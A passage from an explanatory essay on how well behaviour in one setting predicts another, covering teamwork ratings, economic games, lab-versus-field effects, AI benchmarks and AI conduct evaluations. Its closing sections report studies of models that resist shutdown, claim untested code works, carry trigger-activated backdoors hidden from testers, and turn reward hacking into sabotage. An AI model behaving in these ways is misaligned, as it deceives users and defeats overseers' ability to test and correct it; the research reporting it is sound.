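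Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, made a fairer comparison in a real setting. They had 167 business students rate one another's teamwork on the same 13 behaviours in two groups. The first was a study group that had met for four months without knowing that ratings would follow. The second was a five-day project group whose members knew from the start that their ratings would count towards a course grade. On a scale from 0 to 4, ratings were somewhat higher in the project group (an average of 3.37) than in the study group (3.20), and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.34.

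No two students from one study group were in the same project group, so the ratings in one could not directly influence those in the other. But this meant different colleagues rated each student in the two groups, and some may have been stricter or easier to work with. The correlation of 0.34 therefore reflects disagreement between raters as well as real changes in behaviour.

At the start of the course, the students had also taken tests, and 79 of them had done structured interviews. The interviewers asked one set of questions about what the students had done in difficult group situations, and another about what they would do in dilemmas with no obviously correct answer.

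| Measure at the start | With typical teamwork | With maximum teamwork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test of teamwork knowledge | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Practical judgment about study problems | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Interview about future intentions | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Interview about past decisions | 0.34 | 0.11 |

The interviews were better at predicting ordinary teamwork, and the tests were better at predicting teamwork when grades depended on it. Similarly, in Klehe and Latham's statistical model, only ability predicted maximum performance, while both ability and motivation predicted typical performance.

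Other studies disagree about how well ability tests predict ordinary work. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) reports that general mental ability was related to maximum but not typical performance among 96 programmers and 181 employees who handled cash in vaults. Klehe and Anderson cite a 1993 study of supermarket cashiers in which ability predicted maximum speed only slightly better than typical speed.

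Cascio and Aguinis suggest that the mismatch between maximum performance in selection tests and typical performance at work may help to explain why few methods account for more than 25% of the variance in job performance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. This is plausible, but the mismatch reduces predictive accuracy less than one might expect. If the knowledge test in Klehe and Latham's study predicted typical teamwork only through maximum teamwork, the correlation should have been 0.40 × 0.34, or 0.14, but it was 0.32. Students who knew more about teamwork also tended to be more motivated to do it well, so a test of their ability gave some information about their typical behaviour.

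These results may partly explain why structured interviews have the highest figure in the 2022 table even though they resemble the job less than a work sample does. An applicant who describes how he handled a quarrel with a colleague last year is describing a choice he made when no employer was testing him, though he can leave out the worst parts. The business students had less reason to do so than most applicants, because the interviews had no effect on their admission.

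## Laboratory experiments and behaviour in the field

A manager could make two different forecasts from Klehe and Anderson's experiment, in which students looked up prices. The students spent more of their time on the task when the experimenter was watching, so the manager might expect her staff to work harder if she checks on them. That is a forecast about how a treatment affects a group. She might also expect the students who did best in the experiment to be the best workers in her office, which is a forecast about how individuals rank. People who argue about whether laboratory results "generalise" often treat these forecasts as the same, although either can be right when the other is wrong.

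### Games about sharing money

Economists have studied generosity mostly through games played for real money. In a dictator game, the experimenter gives one player a sum such as £10, and that player decides how much to hand over to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would keep it all.

In a public goods game, each of four players receives £10 and decides, at the same time as the others, how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally among the four players. Each pound a player puts in adds £2 to the fund but returns only 50p to that player. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with £20. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends up with £25.

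In a London experiment, 63% of players gave something in the dictator game, and a quarter gave exactly half. In the public goods game, 79% put something into the common fund.

### Scrutiny, stakes and Camerer's reply

In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) doubted that giving in laboratory experiments shows how generous people are elsewhere. In their model, choices depend on money, but also on who is watching, the context, and how researchers select the participants and tasks. A player who knows that a researcher will see his decision may give more than he would in private. The stakes in these experiments are also low, and Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics* explains that in the model money matters more, relative to morality, as the stakes rise. For example, a student who gives away £3 of £10 might keep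 all of £10,000.

These arguments mainly concern how generous people are on average, not who is more generous than whom. Scrutiny changes that ranking only if it affects some people more than others, for example if one person gives more to impress the experimenter and another gives the same amount whether or not anyone is looking.

There is less support for the worry that people who take part in experiments are unusually generous. *Do lab experiments misrepresent social preferences?* reports that students who were more generous in an unrelated donation were no more likely to join experiments. In a trust game, people from the general population repaid more than students did.

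Colin Camerer argued in a 2011 reply to Levitt and List that most experiments aim to test general principles, so they need not imitate a particular market or street. He also argued that laboratory and field results usually agreed when researchers had designed the laboratory experiment to match the field. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, answered that there were still too few field experiments linking the two to draw strong conclusions. Economists deliberately strip context from the standard games, so these games may predict particular acts badly even if Camerer is right.

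### The same people in games and outside

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, tested this by observing the same people in the laboratory and outside it. According to their 2015 working paper, they recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students, for three sessions in one week. In the second session, the participants played seven games, including the two described above. After the third, they collected £30 in small notes and coins and left one at a time. Outside, a research assistant asked each of them for one of five things: help with carrying two boxes, the loan of a phone, or money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself. Of those asked, 88% helped with the boxes, 70% lent their phone, and between 33% and 58% gave money, depending on the cause.

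LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that only one of the 40 correlations between a game decision and behaviour outside the lab was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about two significant correlations. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

About two-thirds of the correlations between the players' decisions in different games were significant, so they were not choosing at random. But the study was too small to distinguish a weak link between behaviour in the games and behaviour in the field from no link at all. Each field situation involved only about 55 people on average, and with that many, a true correlation of 0.14 would reach significance about one time in six. The request to carry boxes was also a strong situation, because only six of the 50 people refused.

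Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also combined the results of earlier studies. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the average correlation in this review was 0.14, and that 39.7% of the correlations were significant. This average is about as low as what Newcomb found for boys at camp. The true average may be even lower, because researchers and journals prefer to publish positive results.

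As with conscientiousness, averaging improves prediction. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023), Wang and Navarro-Martinez had people play three games on seven occasions and report their helpful acts over 14 days. Behaviour in the games correlated weakly with single acts but predicted averages over many acts much better.

### Making the game more like the street

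Camerer's point about matching suggests that changing the game could also improve the forecast. Wang and Navarro-Martinez recruited 440 people in Spain, most of whom played some version of the dictator game with about €5. A few days later, after a second session, the participants crossed a university square where a woman with a bucket asked them to give to a charity. Some weeks later, they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded which links they clicked.

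Each version of the game added one feature of the request in the square. About 100 people who played each version also completed the later session. The correlations were as follows, with 0.18 and 0.58 worked back from the increases that Wang and Navarro-Martinez report:

| Version of the game | With donations in the square | With interest in volunteering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dictator game | 0.21 | 0.16 |
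| The money goes to a charity | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| The player also earns the money first | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| A collector also asks in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Most of the improvement came when players had to earn the money. The last step, from 0.58 to 0.65, could easily be chance.

A correlation of 0.65 is unusually high for two single acts, but the game was almost the same as the situation it was meant to predict. In both, a woman with a bucket asked people for a charitable donation just after they had been paid. The correlation is therefore closer to a measure of temporal stability than of cross-situational consistency. People in the game knew they were in an experiment, so scrutiny does not by itself prevent a game from ranking people by generosity.

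The gain did not extend to volunteering. Donations in the square did not predict interest in volunteering either, with a correlation of 0.02 across 366 people. Both were measured outside the laboratory, so poor transfer is not limited to artificial games.

The amounts people gave also differed between the game and the square. People who gave nothing in the square had given an average of €1.96 out of €5 in the version of the game where they donated unearned money to a charity. A charity that budgeted from that version would have greatly overestimated its donations.

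Social preference games are hard to judge partly because economists rarely specify in advance what the games should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that 34 connected the games to some real setting, ranging from household bargaining to tipping, taxation and military action. Without advance predictions, researchers can easily explain a correlation after finding it, or dismiss the lack of one by saying that the game was never about that behaviour. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla surveyed specialists about which settings they expected each game to match, so that the results of later tests would be harder to explain away.

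### Do effects survive outside the laboratory?

Treatments have a much better record than rankings of individuals. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, collected 38 pairs of average effects, each pair giving the result for one topic in the laboratory and in the field. Some examples, in standard deviations, show how much the pairs varied:

| Topic | Laboratory | Field |
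| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymity and aggression | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Difficult goals and performance | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Violent media and aggression | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Ingratiation and how others evaluate a person | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| Helping, men compared with women | −0.18 | 0.27 |

Across all 38 pairs, laboratory and field effects correlated at 0.73, so topics with large effects in the laboratory tended to have large effects in the field too. Some of the effects were gender differences rather than results of assigned treatments, and for these the laboratory and field effects hardly agreed.

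Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the analysis with 217 pairs from 82 reviews and found almost the same overall correlation, 0.71, after leaving out one extreme case. But the average concealed large differences between branches of psychology:

| Branch | Pairs | Correlation | Effects that changed sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial and organisational | 72 | 0.89 | 3% |
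| Personality | 22 | 0.83 | 5% |
| Social | 80 | 0.53 | 26% |
| All, including smaller branches | 216 | 0.71 | 14% |

About one in seven effects changed sign between the laboratory and the field, meaning that something which increased a behaviour in one setting reduced it in the other. In social psychology, one in four did. Small effects changed sign most often, at 23%, compared with 6% of medium effects and 3% of large ones. Social psychologists study many small effects (their typical result, a correlation of 0.21, is small by the convention Mitchell used), which probably explains part of the difference between the branches.

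A high correlation across topics is also a poor guide to the size of any one effect. In Mitchell's data, laboratory and field effects differed by only 0.01 on average, but the differences had a standard deviation of 0.18, slightly more than the average effect (0.17). *Do effect sizes in psychology laboratory experiments mean anything in reality?* argues that laboratory effects are often inflated and can't reliably predict the size of effects elsewhere. Mitchell's average difference gives no sign that laboratory effects are generally inflated, but the wide spread supports the warning about individual effects.

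Both reviews could include only topics that researchers had studied often enough to combine the results. As Anderson and his colleagues acknowledged, these topics are likely to be successful lines of research. A surprising new finding from one laboratory probably has a worse chance of holding up.

### Why effects transfer better than rankings

In an invented example, four people can give money to charity, first in a laboratory and then in a street. In each place, they have one chance to give when nobody asks them and another when a collector asks. The table shows how many pounds each person gives:

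| Person | Laboratory, not asked | Laboratory, asked | Street, not asked | Street, asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Asking raises the average gift by £1 in both the laboratory and the street, so the average effect transfers. But the correlation between what people give in the laboratory and what they give in the street is zero, whether or not anyone asks. The people who respond to being asked also partly differ, with A and C responding in the laboratory and C and D in the street.

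The averages agree because the changes in individuals' giving between settings cancel out. When nobody asks, B gives £2 more in the street than in the laboratory, and C gives £2 less. These differences make it impossible to forecast either person's giving in the street from the laboratory, but they leave the group's average unchanged.

With only four people, such neat cancelling would be luck. With many, it becomes dependable. If an experimenter assigns n people at random to each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

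σ × √(2/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of individuals' behaviour. For 200 people in each group, this is a tenth of σ, so an effect of half a standard deviation stands out clearly. Studying more people also gives a more precise estimate of the correlation between individuals' behaviour in the two settings, but it doesn't make that correlation any higher. If it is 0.14 among 50 people because they really do change rank, it will still be about 0.14 among 50,000.

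For the same reason, Mitchell's 0.71 and the 0.14 for economic games measure success at different tasks. Mitchell's figure is a correlation across topics, each represented by an average over many people and often many studies, while the figure for games is a correlation across individuals, usually based on one or a few decisions each.

Testing more people in a laboratory does not average out the influence of the laboratory itself, and an effect found there can reverse elsewhere. If flattery works on strangers who meet for half an hour but irritates colleagues who hear it every week, testing another thousand strangers will estimate its effect on strangers more precisely but will not show its effect on colleagues. The same limit applied to conscientiousness at Carleton, where more observations in one setting could not average out the habits specific to that setting.

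### Using laboratory results in a forecast

Suppose a course in controlling anger greatly reduces aggression in several experiments. A hospital could reasonably expect the course to reduce violence among its former patients on average, especially if the people and provocations in the experiments resembled those its patients will meet. But it could not conclude that the patients who were calmest in the experiments will be the calmest at home, or that every patient benefits. An average improvement can include people whom the course doesn't help and some whom it makes worse.

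Experiments on giving can still be useful even though behaviour in dictator games is only weakly linked to donations. A charity may learn from such experiments that people give more when someone asks in person, even if it can't use the games to choose whom to ask.

The confidence a forecaster needs depends on how the result will be used. Mitchell points out that a modest match between laboratory and field may justify further research, but even a close match may not justify an expensive programme. If the laboratory effect is small, a trial in the actual setting is worth paying for first, since nearly a quarter of small laboratory effects reversed direction in the field.

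## Language models' abilities on benchmarks and in use

Researchers can rank both people and language models. A language model is a computer system that learns to continue text. It can therefore answer questions, write programs and, with suitable tools, carry out longer tasks. Developers test each new model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a standard way of scoring. If the models that score highest on a mathematics benchmark also score highest on a programming benchmark, the two benchmarks correlate across models, just as two honesty tests could correlate across children.

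A company that uses benchmark scores to choose a model for customer service is predicting behaviour in one setting from behaviour in another. It needs to know how well scores on one benchmark predict scores on another, and how well any of them predict performance on useful work.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, calculated rank correlations between 15 benchmarks, every pair of which had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so the subject of the test made only a modest difference.

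Other researchers have found similar correlations between benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, that all had scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.82 between eight older benchmarks.

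These figures are far above the correlation of 0.23 between two honesty tests, and they imply a much stronger common factor. When six tests correlate with one another at 0.23, the first principal component accounts for 36% of the variance. In Zhu's data it accounts for 79%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. According to Krakauer, the first component in tests of human intelligence typically accounts for 40 to 60%.

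Epoch AI uses this agreement to put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1 and the model is one unit above the difficulty, it scores 73%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

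Ho and colleagues compared the resulting capability estimates with time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The combined scale accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of these time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Combining observations from many settings helped here for the same reason it would have helped at Carleton, although METR's tasks are also tests rather than ordinary use.

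Benchmarks agree with one another better than honesty tests do, partly because a benchmark score usually averages over hundreds of questions, whereas each honesty test recorded one or a few acts. But averaging can't explain the whole difference, because it could not by itself have raised the correlation between two settings at Carleton above 0.45.

### Old and new models in one ranking

The larger reason is that these studies pool models of very different general ability. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

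An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Four old models score 20 or 30 on each of two benchmarks, with one model for each possible combination of scores. Four new models score 70 or 80, again with one for each combination. The correlation between the benchmarks is zero within each group, but 0.96 across all eight models.

A wide spread of scores among models raises the correlation, the reverse of range restriction. By the formula for range restriction, a correlation of 0.79 would fall to 0.54 among models whose scores were half as spread out, and to 0.31 among models whose scores were a quarter as spread out.

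Krakauer tried to remove the effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and correlating how far models stood above or below the line. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.71. Krakauer compares this with the 0.82 above, but that average comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. Before the adjustment, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance on the five benchmarks, which implies an average correlation of about 0.87. The adjustment therefore probably lowered the correlation by more than the 0.11 in Krakauer's comparison.

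*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined correlations between scores on the 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. When Kearns adjusted for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the internal values set during training), the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

Neither adjustment is quite the same as comparing models of one generation. Developers often release a large model and a small one within weeks of each other, so Krakauer's 0.71 still partly reflects differences in size, while Kearns's 0.48 still partly reflects differences between older and newer models of the same size. Zhu adjusted for release date too, which lowered the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The confidence interval for this drop runs from −5 to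 33 percentage points, so its size is uncertain and there may be no drop at all.

Krakauer also looked at separate periods, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 |

The last row covers only four models, so it is weak evidence that newer models have become more specialised or that, as Krakauer suggests, models built to reason at length were pulling away from the rest. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, and gives the standard error of a rank correlation near zero as about 0.27 for 15 models. By the same reasoning, the standard error for four models is about 0.58, so 0.43 could easily be chance.

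The older benchmarks had also become too easy. When every recent model scores above 90%, the few points between them are largely noise. An easy test is a strong situation, like a red light, because it makes good and very good models look alike.

The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are sampled. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.635 between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, among 188 mostly well-known models. In that sample, models that did better at one tended to do worse at the other. Across a wider range of model sizes, the correlation is about +0.5, and larger models tend to be better at both.

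The correlation a forecaster should use depends on the choice she faces. The high pooled figures are relevant if she is deciding whether to replace a three-year-old model with a current one, and almost any benchmark will rank those two correctly. But the pooled figures greatly overstate how informative a benchmark is for choosing between two leading models released the same month. The correlation for current leading models is still uncertain. The adjusted averages of 0.48 and 0.71 suggest it is often above 0.4, but it can be well below that for individual pairs of benchmarks.

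### One ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" case, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

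Benchmark scores look much the same whether a model's ability is general or its developers worked on each improvement separately. If the ability is general, a model with high scores should also do well at new kinds of task that nobody has tested. But high scores are weak evidence about tasks the developers neglected if each improvement took separate work.

The analysis found some evidence for the contingent case. The general component accounted for about half the variance. A second component, much weaker and statistically borderline, distinguished models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which has concentrated on programming and similar tasks. Ho and colleagues noticed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark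 than its general capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images.

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in his data is mostly a proxy for scale, and model size accounted for about 47% of the factor's variance. Larger models might have more of one general ability, or they might have learned more separate skills, and his results fit either explanation. Scores also correlated more strongly between similar tasks, as behaviour had between similar situations at Wediko. Scores on two parts of the benchmark that involved looking up attributes in a list correlated at 0.93, while scores on a part about sports and a part about working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11.

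Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the quality it is named for. A model can do well on a mathematics benchmark because it saw the questions in training, or fail because the answer key is wrong. Kearns cites studies in which rewording questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, substantially changed the scores. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, which found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity and 16% with estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests for comparing models.

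Zhu tested whether four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work measure something distinct from other benchmarks. One of the four was GDPval, in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks. If the work benchmarks measured something distinct, they should form their own factor, but by the rule Zhu had set in advance, they did not. A simple average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variance in its score on a work benchmark, and a prediction from three factors accounted for 81%. The other scores included those on the remaining work benchmarks, so some of this accuracy came from very similar tests.

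A benchmark whose scores other benchmarks predict this well may still be a poor guide to real work. Most of the benchmarks give the model a complete description of the task at the start. In two of the four work benchmarks, the model instead has to find out what a simulated customer needs during a conversation, but these too score the result by a fixed procedure. If real jobs are often vaguer and harder to score, the benchmarks could all fail to measure the same necessary abilities and still predict one another's scores well. Zhu therefore leaves open whether the scores predict performance on professional tasks outside the leaderboard.

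### Scores and what people prefer

The website LMArena ranks models in a setting closer to actual use than benchmarks are. People put a question to two anonymous models and choose the answer they prefer. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu combined benchmark scores into a single measure of capability and found that it had a correlation of 0.70 with the LMArena ranking across 69 models.

This is a correlation between tests and a kind of use, and it is well above 0.4. It also pools old and new models. Capability correlated with release date at 0.88 across 757 models. If people's preferences correlated with release date at 0.7, which is a guess, the correlation between capability and preference among models of the same age would be

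(0.70 − 0.88 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.88²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.25

If the guess were 0.6 instead, the result would be 0.45. A company choosing between current models therefore needs the correlation within one generation, which is probably lower than 0.70.

People on the website also often judge an answer without checking whether it is right or trying to use it. A confident, well-written answer about a tax return may win the vote even if following it would cost someone money.

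Smaller comparisons give mixed results. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared five models' ranking in multilingual conversations with their rankings elsewhere. The multilingual ranking put eight of the ten pairs of models in the same order as LMArena did, but only five in the same order as BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information online. Chance alone would give five on average, and with only five models, neither result is statistically significant.

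### Novices in a laboratory

The contrast between tests and use is sharper in biology. Götting and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 43.8% of questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, compared with 22.1% for expert virologists answering questions in their own areas. Scores like this raised the worry that models could help untrained people do dangerous work.

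*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

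That is four people against five, so the result is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters. More detailed measures suggest some benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis of all the tasks combined, chosen after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

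A benchmark scores a model's answers to precise questions, but participants in the trial had only a broad goal, such as keeping cells alive, and had to work out what to ask. They also had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, operate equipment without being shown how, and notice when the advice was wrong. In one task the models often produced incorrect genetic sequences. Participants using the models ordered their first materials sooner than those without them, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work.

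The comparison with experts also measures something different from the trial. A model may outscore a virologist on a test and still add little for a novice whose main difficulty is keeping a dish of cells free of contamination. Participants could switch freely between several models, so the trial can't show whether models with higher test scores helped more. It measured the average effect of access to mid-2025 models. Later models, or people more practised at using them, might do better.

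### Writing code and releasing software

Programming benchmarks usually run automated tests on a model's code, so they can miss faults that a person would notice. In METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), a small study of 18 tasks from real software projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready for the project to accept. The code often lacked documentation, included too few tests of its own and was hard to maintain. A model could quickly raise its test score by making its code work, yet leave maintainers with almost as much to fix.

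METR also measured how AI tools affected people's work, in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them faster. The developers knew things about their projects that the models did not, and they spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and correcting those answers.

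The result is now an outdated estimate of what the tools can do. METR's follow-up, reported in 2026, suggested that developers worked faster with later tools. But many developers kept certain tasks out of the experiment because they no longer wanted to do them without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the trial could not give a reliable estimate of the gain.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not. The number of code changes developers saved rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% with tools that work alongside the programmer, and by a cumulative 180% once developers also used agents that work on their own.

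Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, the extra activity led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to use it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the simplest version of such a model, where the two matter equally, output is

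(½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. However large A becomes, output can never rise by more than 26%.

Even a perfect forecast of how much code a model can write would poorly predict how much useful software a company will release, because that also depends on how many people the company has to review the code and whether anyone wants the product. These figures come from comparing developers who chose to adopt the tools with others who did not, so part of the rise may reflect developers adopting a tool just as they started a busy project. Downloads may also take longer to respond than releases.

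### Research questions without a known answer

Research is harder to score than software because nobody has the answer in advance. Kirgis and colleagues addressed this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) by using two finished but unpublished papers. They gave AI agents the central question of each paper, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work.

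The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. An engineering task resembles a benchmark, because the agent can run its program and see whether it works. On an open research question, the agent has no such check, and must decide which experiments would be informative, recognise misleading results and judge when to abandon an approach. In ordinary use, a researcher working with the agent would make many of these decisions, so the study may understate how useful the agents are as assistants.

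Two papers are enough to show that good engineering doesn't guarantee good research, but not how closely engineering and research ability are related across models. The graders had also answered the same questions, so they were well informed but perhaps hard to satisfy with a different approach. To calculate a correlation, researchers would have to give many models the same questions and have experts grade every attempt. Each attempt would take six days and cost thousands of dollars, and with 15 models the correlation would still have a standard error of about 0.27.

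## Language models' conduct in tests and in deployment

A language model that can write working code may still claim to have tested it when it hasn't. Developers therefore test a model's conduct as well as its abilities before release, such as whether it invents facts, gives in to users who are wrong, helps with crimes or tries to avoid human control. They then have to forecast how it will behave with millions of users. As with the supermarket cashiers, they need to predict its typical behaviour rather than its best performance in a test.

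### Self-descriptions and behaviour

The easiest way to test a model's conduct is to ask the model about itself. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard questionnaires on personality and self-control, then set them tasks that psychologists use to study related behaviour in people. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over in a game where good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

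Only about 24% of the associations between the models' self-described traits and their behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as much more agreeable, but had little consistent effect on how often they gave in to users.

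The study compares questionnaires with behaviour, as Mischel's "personality coefficient" did, so it can't show whether behaviour in one task predicts behaviour in another. A reliable association could also help a forecaster even if it ran in the "wrong" direction. Much of the analysis compared repeated runs of the same model, and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, questionnaire answers varied little between runs, which shrinks correlations. Even so, the results are a good reason not to rely on a model's account of its own character.

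### Agreement between tests of conduct

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored models on 37 behaviours and found a general factor, meaning that models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on most others. Self-preservation, the tendency to resist being shut down or replaced, was the only behaviour that ran against the general factor, so a good overall score is poor evidence about it. All the scenarios were in English, so the study can't show whether good conduct carries over to other languages.

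In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found even closer agreement between two very different tests. They had 15 models from four developers reply to messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Another model judged whether anything was wrong with each reply. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order on both tests.

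This correlation is far above 0.4, but the ranking mixes older and newer models, as do the high correlations between ability benchmarks. Both sets of scores followed a similar trend over time, so release date alone could account for much of the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts, rather than the serious misconduct it was designed to find. Both sets of scores come from tests, so they don't measure how the models behaved with actual users.

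### Narrow training with broad effects

Training experiments also suggest that some dispositions are general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. When the researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, it sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should rule over people. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, while the original model gave no such answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

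The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This suggests that the models had generalised a readiness to harm the user, not just a habit of writing bad code.

These results are strong evidence that how a model behaves in one setting is connected to how it behaves in others. Hostile answers to harmless questions are therefore a warning about the rest of a model's conduct, but good answers are weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. In one version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a particular trigger. The model then behaved badly in unrelated conversations too, but only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found almost no bad behaviour.

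*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat made the model behave well in tests that resembled chat, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. A forecaster who relied on the chat-like tests would therefore have been misled about its behaviour in those tasks.

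Other misconduct doesn't seem to spread like this. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes an early version of its o3 model that often misbehaved in tests of deception. The researchers also gave it some of the tests used to detect emergent misalignment and found no misconduct.

### How models recognise tests

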